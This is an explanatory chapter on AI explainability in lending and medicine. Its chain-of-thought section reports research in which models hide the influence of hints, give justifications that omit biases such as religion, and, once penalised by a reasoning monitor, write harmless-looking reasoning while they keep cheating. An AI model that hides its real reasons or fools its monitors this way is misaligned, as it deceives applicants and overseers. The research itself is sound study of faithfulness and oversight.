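Explanations of decisions about many applicants can still support an investigation into disparate impact. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a fairness test that uses explanations as its data, and found the test more stable with SHAP than with LIME. An investigator could similarly compare explanations across groups to find inputs that deserve a closer look, such as one cited mostly in letters to one group.

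Unreliable explanations could also complicate a lawsuit. If an employer or lender gives one reason for a decision and later gives another, a lawyer may argue that both were meant to hide discrimination. With SHAP, the reasons may have changed only because the software drew a different random sample. Unless the employer or lender kept its original settings, neither side could easily tell whether sampling had caused the change.

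## Can a language model explain its own decisions?

SHAP and LIME rank the inputs to a decision, whereas a language model can write the applicant a paragraph explaining it. Suppose the imaginary bank's language model recommends refusing the nurse's loan, and the bank asks it why. The reply might cite her card debt, late payments and new job, and describe how much weight the model gave each. She could also ask what to change first and get a sensible answer.

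The reasons a language model gives for a decision are one more output of the model, and they may not show how it reached the decision, even if they read like an ideal refusal letter. Training mostly rewards correct or well-liked answers, which puts little direct pressure on the model to report its own calculations accurately. Reasons that it writes after a decision cannot have influenced that decision. Most research on faithfulness concentrates on the chain of thought, which comes before the answer and so can influence it.

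### What faithful reasons would require

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four conditions, which here apply to the nurse's refusal:

- Each step matters. If someone changes "two late payments" to "no late payments" in the middle of the reasoning and the model still reaches the same conclusion, the payments were probably decoration.
- The decision depends on the reasoning. A model that had in effect settled on a refusal before it wrote anything would fail this condition.
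- The reasoning is complete. It can skip minor calculations, but if the nurse's religion changed the result, the reasoning has to include it.
- The reasoning is sound, so that each step follows from the last. Barez and colleagues are less strict about this condition, because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately.

Completeness matters most for a refusal letter, since US credit law does not let a lender leave out a principal reason.

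Models can fail these conditions even on simple sums. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers traced the calculation inside the model and found that it relied partly on a kind of memorised table for numbers of roughly that size. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

### Planting a hint

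Few people can trace a model's calculations, so most researchers use a simpler test of whether its stated reasoning is faithful. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches its answer to C, the hint very likely caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, the correct option was always in the same position in the prompt's example questions. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong, which reduced their accuracy by up to 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models never mentioned the ordering in their explanations and instead argued for whichever option they had chosen.

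Newer models do better, but unevenly. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six types of hint. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% of cases (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

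These percentages describe the full reasoning, which users often don't see because many models write it as a long hidden text before giving a short answer. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, March 2026), compared the hidden text with the answer in 10,506 cases where one of the same 12 models had followed a misleading hint. It searched both for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

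| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Hidden reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the best result in the first study, but in 92.5% of its cases the words appeared only in the hidden reasoning. None of the 819 visible answers from GPT-OSS-120B contained the words. Qwen3.5-27B was the most open, with the words appearing only in the hidden reasoning in 19.6% of its cases. A bank's own records could therefore contain a fuller account of a refusal than the letter it sends.

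The type of hint also mattered. Models that followed a professor's opinion usually mentioned it in both texts. When the hint was that someone had obtained the answer improperly, in 62.7% of cases words related to the hint appeared only in the hidden reasoning.

Searching for words probably overstates how often the hidden reasoning acknowledges a hint's influence, because a text can mention a professor without stating that the answer came from him. Words such as "professor" appeared in about 98% of the cases with that hint, but in the first study a language model acting as judge counted only 53.9% of such cases as acknowledging the hint's influence. Some researchers object that hint tests overstate unfaithfulness. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same reasoning gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

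The source of a hint can also affect whether a model's reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports tests of 15 models that received a preference either from the user or through a tool, meaning other software that the model calls, as a bank's model might do to fetch a credit report. In all 15, the preference more often influenced the answer without appearing in the reasoning when it came through a tool than when it came from the user.

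### Searching for factors that the reasons leave out

Nobody plants hints in a loan application, but it may contain an applicant's religion or show that she writes imperfect English. Paired tests can reveal whether such details change a decision, provided that someone suspects them in the first place. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for suspects:

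1. Software sorts the applications into groups of similar ones and picks 30 examples.
2. A language model reads the examples and proposes factors that might affect decisions. It does not see any decisions by the model under test.
3. For each factor, software writes two versions of many applications, one that makes the factor prominent and one that removes it. Another model rejects factors whose versions differ in other ways.
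4. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
5. A factor counts as an unmentioned bias if it changes significantly more decisions in one direction than in the other, and if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

The search starts with about 200 applications per factor and doubles the number at each stage. It stops early if the result is already clear or a significant result has become very unlikely, which cuts the cost by about a third.

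Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since replaced several of them.

| Task | Applications | Unmentioned biases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews for a software job | 1,336 | Five models favoured women, five favoured applicants with signs of being Black, and one favoured Spanish speakers |
| Loans | 2,500 | Five models favoured women, three favoured fluent English, two favoured formal writing, two favoured ethnic minorities and one favoured minority religions |
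| University admission | 1,500 | Three models favoured women and four favoured ethnic minorities |

The effects were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. In one pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other. In the rejection, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem, but in the approval it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across all 2,500 pairs, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 93 more people. It cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the pairs where the two decisions differed.

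All the gender and race effects in these three tasks favoured women or minorities, whereas Bowen and colleagues found that the models they tested recommended more mortgage denials for Black applicants. In either case, an applicant whom the model would have approved under a different name gets reasons about debt or income that don't mention the name's effect. The preference for fluent English, which reached 4.8 points in Gemma 3 27B, could particularly affect recent immigrants. Someone who wrote an awkward covering letter would be unlikely to guess that it had counted against her.

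A search that tries many factors will find some effects by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues made the threshold for significance stricter as the number of factors grew. They also checked the method in several other ways:

- They instructed a model to apply known biases, in some cases secretly and in others openly. The search found 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones.
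- Two people read 100 samples of reasoning and judged whether each cited the factor. The software agreed with their joint verdict 84% of the time, and its mistakes mostly made it miss biases.
- They repeated the loan search five times on one model. It found a gender bias every time and a preference for fluent English four times, and the runs never contradicted each other.

These checks make the overall pattern credible, but the individual figures are less certain. About a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The rewritten applications may also differ in ways the quality check missed, and the search can't find a factor the language model never proposes.

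The search is also limited because it counts a factor as mentioned even when the reasoning dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast often described an applicant's background as irrelevant to the loan. If the background did affect the decision, this explanation would be more misleading than not mentioning the background, yet the search would exclude the factor. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that this made Grok's results harder to interpret.

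An unmentioned factor can be fair. Spanish might be useful in some jobs, although the advertisement in this test did not ask for it. The search produces a list of factors to investigate, and a lender would still have to judge whether each is a legitimate reason.

### How realistic details bring out bias in hiring

The résumés in that test came from Karvonen and Marks's hiring study, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, in which anti-bias instructions failed in realistic settings and the effects were larger. The added context included the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With these details, Mistral Small 24B went from favouring Black candidates by 2 points to favouring them by 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

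The careers page's praise for diversity doesn't seem to explain the gaps, which remained about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted every such phrase from the description of Meta. Asking the models to write out their reasoning before deciding removed the gaps, but they returned when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could hardly have predicted either result.

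Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither check found any mention of race or gender. They then looked at 63 résumés where changing the candidate's race or gender had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The reasoning for those decisions never mentioned either characteristic.

A change to the models' internals worked better than instructions. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates in every layer. To find out how these numbers track race, Karvonen and Marks ran a separate set of synthetic cases through each model and compared the average activations for Black and white people. The difference gives a direction *u*, scaled to length 1, along which the two groups separate. When the model reads a real résumé, the software replaces its activations *v* with:

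*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) × *u*

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far the activations lie along the direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the average is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, the software sets this value to 2 for every résumé without changing the rest of the activations. It does the same for gender.

The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most cases and below 2.5 in all. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni network, which would have remained if only names had been deleted from the résumés. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and the smallest model lost the most.

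The method doesn't require data on the race of real applicants, which many lenders lack or keep from their modellers. It is unclear whether a court would still count the edit as a use of race. Karvonen and Marks tested the method on only four open-weight models, and only for differences between Black and white candidates and between men and women. It probably needs new tests before a bank could use it for lending, or to address bias based on age or disability.

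### What researchers can read inside a model

Karvonen and Marks could edit one direction without understanding the rest of the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to trace how the whole model gets from input to output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys their methods. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations into features, each ideally corresponding to a single concept, such as late payments. Other methods link features into circuits, the paths by which features affect one another and the answer. Researchers can also add a direction to the activations to change a model's behaviour, or edit its parameters to replace a specific fact.

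Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) describes a set of internal patterns in Claude, which it calls the J-space. Each pattern is linked to a word that the model may write later. When the model completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the pattern for "spider" appears, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. If researchers replace it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changes from 8 to 6. This is stronger evidence of how the model reached its answer than the model's own written explanation would be, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the result changed with it.

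The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When Anthropic removed its contents, performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. If a yes-or-no loan recommendation resembles those simpler tasks, some of its causes may never pass through the J-space, the part researchers can read.

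*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses the J-space to look for unfaithful reasoning. Its results suggest that faithful and unfaithful reasoning leave different traces as their content moves through a model's layers, and software might one day use these differences to flag suspect explanations.

Another approach translates activations into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains how one copy of a model learns to describe activations in words and a second copy learns to rebuild the activations from the description. A description is judged by how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals. Anthropic tested the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motivation. An auditor with access to the descriptions identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without them.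 The descriptions sometimes include details that are plainly absent from the text the model was given, and similar mistakes about the model's reasoning would be harder to catch.

These tools are less good at showing what would have changed the result, which is what an applicant would ask. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a language model read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change another model's behaviour. Access to any of three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders and Anthropic's descriptions, did not improve the predictions. The tools' output often included both the cause and the effect but hardly ever connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, Anthropic's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

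Running the experiment was much more informative. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After Karvonen and colleagues' software renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in the next 30 attempts. The original names had apparently misled it. A full investigation like this cost about $1 to $2, so a lender could afford one for a disputed loan refusal.

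Karvonen and colleagues also used the results of such experiments to train models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved considerably, including on types of conversation not in the training data. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. A model may therefore become better at predicting whether it would have approved an applicant with half the card debt than at explaining why it refused them.

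### How much of a model's behaviour these methods explain

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of a large model's behaviour researchers can explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says they can explain only a fraction, and warns that an auditor who finds no sign of deception in the part examined may wrongly declare the whole model safe. The J-space's share of internal activity doesn't provide this figure, because a small part of the activity can matter a lot for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

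Results from small models show that an explanation can seem good but fail to account for the model's mistakes, which are the cases a bank would most want explained. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and Zhang, 2026) examined circuits that researchers had found in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, for the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. When the full model answered correctly, the circuits gave the same answer in 97.3% to 99.5% of cases. When it made a mistake, they reproduced the mistake in only 11.4% to 41.7% of cases.

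*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that its method maps how information flows through a model, but that nobody can calculate the model's output from the map alone. A complete explanation would be a procedure that gives the same results as the model.

### When the written reasoning is necessary

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues conclude that written reasoning alone isn't enough to explain a model. They suggest that part of the problem is how language models work. A model carries out many calculations in parallel and may reach the same answer by several routes, so a chain of thought, which is a single sequence of sentences, will usually leave something out.

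They also found that many researchers ignore this. Of 1,000 papers on chain of thought from mid-2024 to mid-2025, 21.7% relied on the text as a true account of the model's reasoning. The share was 40% among the 35 papers on medicine and 23% among the 13 on law and finance, though both groups are small. GPT-4o did the initial sorting, and practice may have improved since.

The main counterargument is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing down intermediate steps. In those tasks the text is part of the calculation, like the written steps in long division. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by inserting a mistake into a model's reasoning and making the model continue from there. If the answer depends on the text, the mistake should affect the answer.

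Gemma 2 9B let mistakes carry through in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The type of mistake differed between some of these tests, so Jia and Mu also inserted wrong numbers into harder arithmetic problems, where 64.5% of the mistakes carried through. The pattern was similar in a Llama model but weaker in a DeepSeek model trained specifically to reason, which was less likely to let mistakes carry through. All three models are small, so the percentages may not hold for current commercial systems.

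This supports using a chain of thought to monitor complex tasks. A model planning a long cyberattack, for example, may have to write down enough of the plan for a monitor to notice. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning text can be useful in this way and suggest judging its faithfulness task by task.

Their disagreement with the defenders of chain of thought is therefore fairly narrow, and lending is one of the unfavourable cases for chain of thought. Karvonen and Marks point out that models don't need to write out reasons to reach a decision on a résumé, but can easily produce plausible ones. The same is probably true of an ordinary loan file. Even if a model has to write out the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, Jia and Mu's experiment shows only that such steps can influence the answer, and the text can still omit another cause. Claude Sonnet 4 used the correct ratio in both versions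 of the loan application, but its judgement of that ratio changed with the applicant's religion.

Better training may help, but the evidence is mixed. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no comparable training in reasoning. But Arcuschin and colleagues tested loan applications on a reasoning model and a similar model without that training, and found the same number of unmentioned biases in both.

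Training a model to write acceptable reasoning can teach it to hide bad behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which developers penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept cheating. A bank that penalised every mention of religion in its model's reasoning could similarly lose the only visible sign that religion affected the model's decisions.

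## What does explainability cost in accuracy, and does it help people decide?

A lender that distrusts explanations of complex models could use an interpretable model instead, but its decisions may be less accurate. For tables of data such as loan files, the loss is often small compared with conventional machine learning, though newer models have widened the gap. It is also unclear whether explanations help people make better decisions. In most experiments, they made people follow a model's advice more often without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

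### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age, income or number of previous arrests. On such data, she writes, complex and simple models often perform about equally well.

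One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score for criminal defendants that needs more than 130 inputs. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of three rules that software had derived from the data. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and a modern machine-learned model would be harder to match.

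Rudin's credit example is more relevant to the imaginary bank. In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a complex model of loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well on the same data, and one of them won a prize.

She also argues that an interpretable model can end up more accurate. In her work predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the performance of different methods varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

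Rudin therefore proposes banning complex models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. She also makes a milder proposal, which would require companies to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. This would add little work for most banks, since they already compare new models with a baseline. She concedes that interpretable models can take more computing and expertise to build, and that suppliers would struggle to charge for a score simple enough for customers to copy onto a card.

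### Types of interpretable model

Rule lists and decision trees lead the reader through a series of conditions. To keep them short, the software can search for the model that minimises:

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it corrects the predictions for at least 1% of the cases. Finding the best list is a hard computing problem in general, but Rudin reports that a program found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

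Most other interpretable models for tables add up separate effects. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) gives the general form:

*f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + *f*₃(*x*₃, *x*₄) + …

The bank can plot each term with one input as a curve and each term with two inputs as a coloured grid. The curve for income might fall steeply up to €30,000 and then level off, meaning that income above that hardly lowers the risk. If every curve is a straight line, the model is linear, and if the slopes are also whole numbers of points, it is a scoring system. The explainable boosting machine, a popular modern version, builds its curves from many small decision trees.

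Additive models can't represent a pattern that depends on five inputs at once. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that they lose accuracy on data dominated by such patterns, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

### Many equally accurate models

Rudin has a technical reason for expecting accurate interpretable models to exist in many fields. For any dataset, she considers all the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best, which she calls the Rashomon set. Because the data are finite, this set is often large and its models make different predictions. She argues that such a large and varied set probably includes an interpretable model.

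Suppose a bank tests its models on 1,000 applicants and the best one gets 90% right. The margin of error is about two percentage points, so the bank has little reason to prefer this model to a simpler one that scores 89%. With 100,000 test cases, the margin shrinks to about 0.2 points. A large lender can therefore detect differences that a small one can't, and may have less reason to treat the simpler model as equally good.

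The argument gives reason to expect an interpretable model but doesn't prove that one exists for a given problem. It also raises a difficulty for people who read these models to learn about the world. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* points out that additive models with similar accuracy can show quite different curves. A curve for income shows exactly how one model treats income, but an equally good model might treat it differently. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared methods for fitting additive models and also reports that they led to different insights.

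### London's case for tested accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London took the opposing view on medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin to treat pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and lithium has stabilised patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases, doctors had good evidence that patients improved.

London adds that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved this. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate diagnosis can mean a missed illness or a needless test.

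He proposes strict testing instead. Regulators would limit each system to the tasks for which developers had shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test it on several datasets and compare it with standard care in trials on new patients, and its accuracy would continue to be checked afterwards.

The two sides disagree about a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, but some of them might have died if a hospital had used the score to decide who could go home. Rich Caruana and colleagues preferred an interpretable model, in which doctors could see the effect of asthma and correct it. London replies that the network correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and that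 the mistake would be to use it to decide who could go home.

London is right about the prediction, but someone still has to notice that the decision is a different question. A test on past patients would not have revealed the danger, because those patients had received intensive care. A trial on new patients might have revealed it, but would have put them at some risk. A doctor could have seen the danger in the interpretable model before any trial.

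The comparison with drugs has another weakness. Aspirin doesn't change when a hospital buys new equipment, but Rudin notes that a model's accuracy can fall sharply with a different X-ray machine. A good trial result may therefore not last. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, finds a compelling case against unexplainable systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

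Rudin and London mostly start from different facts. Rudin thinks that using a model people can understand usually means losing little accuracy, while London considers cases where it means losing a lot. Which of them is right about a particular use depends largely on how much accuracy would be lost.

### The gap on tables of data

Many comparisons use AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repays. On a 100-point scale, guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100.

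The evidence is mixed on whether explainable credit models are less accurate. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes logistic regression, which produces a simple linear score, as still the default in regulated consumer lending. It cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which those combining many models consistently gained 3 to 5 points. FICO's competition data showed no gap.

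The gap is smaller for predicting reoffending. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) compared both kinds of model on data from Kentucky. The gap between the best interpretable models and the best complex ones was 0.7 to 0.9 points for reoffending within two years and 0.4 to 1.5 points for reoffending within six months.

Additive models have sometimes predicted better than more complex models on hospital records. In their 2015 study of pneumonia deaths, Caruana and colleagues reported an AUC of about 86 for an additive model with terms for some pairs of variables, and 85 for random forests.

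Broader comparisons also suggest that the loss in accuracy depends on the type of interpretable model. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine learning methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. *XNNTab* (2025) compares a new interpretable neural network with other models on seven datasets, using a score that combines precision and the true positive rate. The best interpretable model matched the best complex one on one dataset and was 6.4 points behind at worst. Logistic regression was more than 40 points behind on three datasets. A company that tries only the simplest alternative could easily overestimate how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model.

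The bank would also have to test several interpretable models, because it is hard to know in advance which will do best. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 of them on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, but the others had no stable ranking, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't predict which model would do best.

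Developers have since introduced tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained on a huge number of mostly artificial tables. The bank gives such a model its past loans and their outcomes, and the model predicts the outcome of a new application without further training. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on one such model by its developers, states that these models have replaced boosted trees, which the imaginary bank uses, as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks.

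A leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026) shows the change on 38 datasets. It uses Elo ratings, where a higher rating means a method wins more often. The last column shows how far each method's error was from the best method's error on each dataset.

| Method | Interpretable? | Elo rating | Average shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | Yes | 1,027 | 33% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes | 1,268 | 23% |
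| XGBoost (boosted trees) | No | 1,340 | 20% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 1,375 | 20% |
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | No | 1,626 | 14% |
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | No | 1,929 | 4% |

On the usual Elo scale, these ratings imply that the explainable boosting machine would beat LightGBM on about 35% of datasets and LimiX-2 on about 2%. The shortfalls are relative, so they look larger than the differences in AUC. For a model with an AUC of 90, a shortfall of 23% would mean that the best method scored about 92.3.

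The new models do well on credit data too. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. TabPFN-3 and a similar model had the best average results, and the gains were largest on datasets with few loans or few defaults. Small banks and lenders offering a new type of loan might therefore benefit most. Rudin's claim that there is usually no significant gap was fairly well supported when the comparison was with boosted trees, but it is harder to defend when the comparison is with these models.

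### The gap on images and text

Unlike income or age, a single pixel in a photograph means almost nothing, so an additive model of pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. Rudin accepts that neural networks are much better at analyzing images and proposes changing how they produce their outputs.

The prototype network that she helped to develop compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities to reach its answer. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. On photographs of 200 bird species, its developers reported that it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks it was based on. But only the last step is interpretable. The network still calculates internally how similar two heads are, and a person may not see the resemblance.

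An interpretable model can classify a text by giving each word or pair of words a weight and adding up the weights. On a standard set of film reviews, a 2012 method of this type correctly classified about 91% as positive or negative. By 2019, large neural networks reached about 96%, which cut mistakes by more than half. Adding up word weights works less well where meaning depends on context, as in "not nearly as bad as I expected".

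No interpretable model can write a summary or answer open questions about a contract anywhere near as well as a language model. For these tasks, a company usually has to choose between a model nobody fully understands and a person. But this is a weak argument for using a language model on an ordinary loan file, because conventional models typically do better there.

### What two points of accuracy are worth

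Suppose the bank makes 100,000 loan decisions a year. An interpretable model gets 90% of them right and a complex one 92%, so the complex model makes 2,000 fewer mistakes. If half of each model's mistakes are refusals of people who would have repaid, the bank would wrongly refuse 1,000 more people a year with the interpretable model.

Now suppose a software update starts sending monthly incomes to the model as if they were annual ones. For the affected applications, each model is right only half the time. Loan officers can read the interpretable model's points for income and notice the fault after a tenth of those applications have been processed, but nobody notices it in the complex model.

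| Faulty applications | Mistakes by the interpretable model | Mistakes by the complex model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,040 | 8,420 |
| 10,000 | 10,400 | 12,200 |

The complex model loses its whole advantage once an unnoticed fault affects roughly 5% of applications. If faults are rare or small, it remains the better choice.

These figures favour the interpretable model because they are based on the assumption that someone reads it. The bank could also protect the complex model with an alarm that goes off when the average income suddenly drops by more than 90%. Such checks take little effort and considerably weaken the argument for interpretability based on faulty inputs.

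Faults that were already in the training data are harder to catch by checking inputs for unusual values. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the image, which identified the type of machine. The images would have passed any such check. Rudin thinks an interpretable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have exposed the problem.

A model with fewer inputs also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Many of these errors may not change the result, but Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes determined bail decisions.

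### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

An explanation could justify some loss of accuracy if it helped people overrule the model when it was wrong. To test this, researchers have to include cases where the model is wrong.

The most informative medical experiment is a randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing problems and asked for diagnoses. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Some then saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and some from a model with a deliberate bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia because a patient was at least 80. About half also saw explanations, which were chest X-rays highlighting the areas that had influenced the model.

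| Advice shown | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations of the biased model highlighted areas that had little to do with the diagnosis, which could have warned the clinicians. But the explanations restored only about two of the eleven points lost, and this improvement was not statistically significant. The trial used written cases, so clinicians might behave differently with patients they can examine.

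*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not significant and amounts to about seven more correct answers out of 875.

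*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations written by language models increased people's reliance on the AI but did not meaningfully improve accuracy. When the explanations were persuasive, fewer participants did better than the AI, and decision times were longer and more variable. The paper cites a 2022 meta-analysis which found that explanations based on inputs or rules often provide no benefit over the prediction alone.

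Other experiments do find a benefit. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the odds of a correct decision were 16% higher with an explanation, enough to take someone from being right 70% of the time to about 73%. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the experiment gives no evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

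Average accuracy can be misleading because it can rise even when explanations make people worse at catching errors. Suppose an explanation makes people follow a model's advice in an extra 10% of cases, whether or not the advice is correct. If the model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, people make 90 more correct decisions and 10 more wrong ones. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with explanations, but the study's participants saw only correct advice, so it didn't test what happens when the model is wrong.

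Researchers call it overreliance when people accept an AI system's wrong output or leave a decision to it when they shouldn't. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier work showing that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their facts or logic. A loan officer could easily do the same with a fluent paragraph from a language model.

### When explanations have helped

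Explanations seem to work best when they make the AI's answer easy to check. In experiments with 731 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked people to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people followed wrong advice less often when an explanation made the AI's route easy to check. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. People also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more for a correct answer.

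*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with help from a language model. Explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. People can check a source, and a contradiction shows that at least one statement is wrong.

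*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of AI advice on tutoring, cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. People also questioned the AI more when its visual and written explanations conflicted. When both explanations were wrong in the same way, they could doubly mislead people.

The effect of an explanation also depends on when it is shown. *Adjust for Trust* tested giving people supporting explanations when they trusted the AI too little and counterarguments when they trusted it too much. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% among people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. To use this approach, a bank would first need a way to tell how much its loan officers trusted the model at a given moment.

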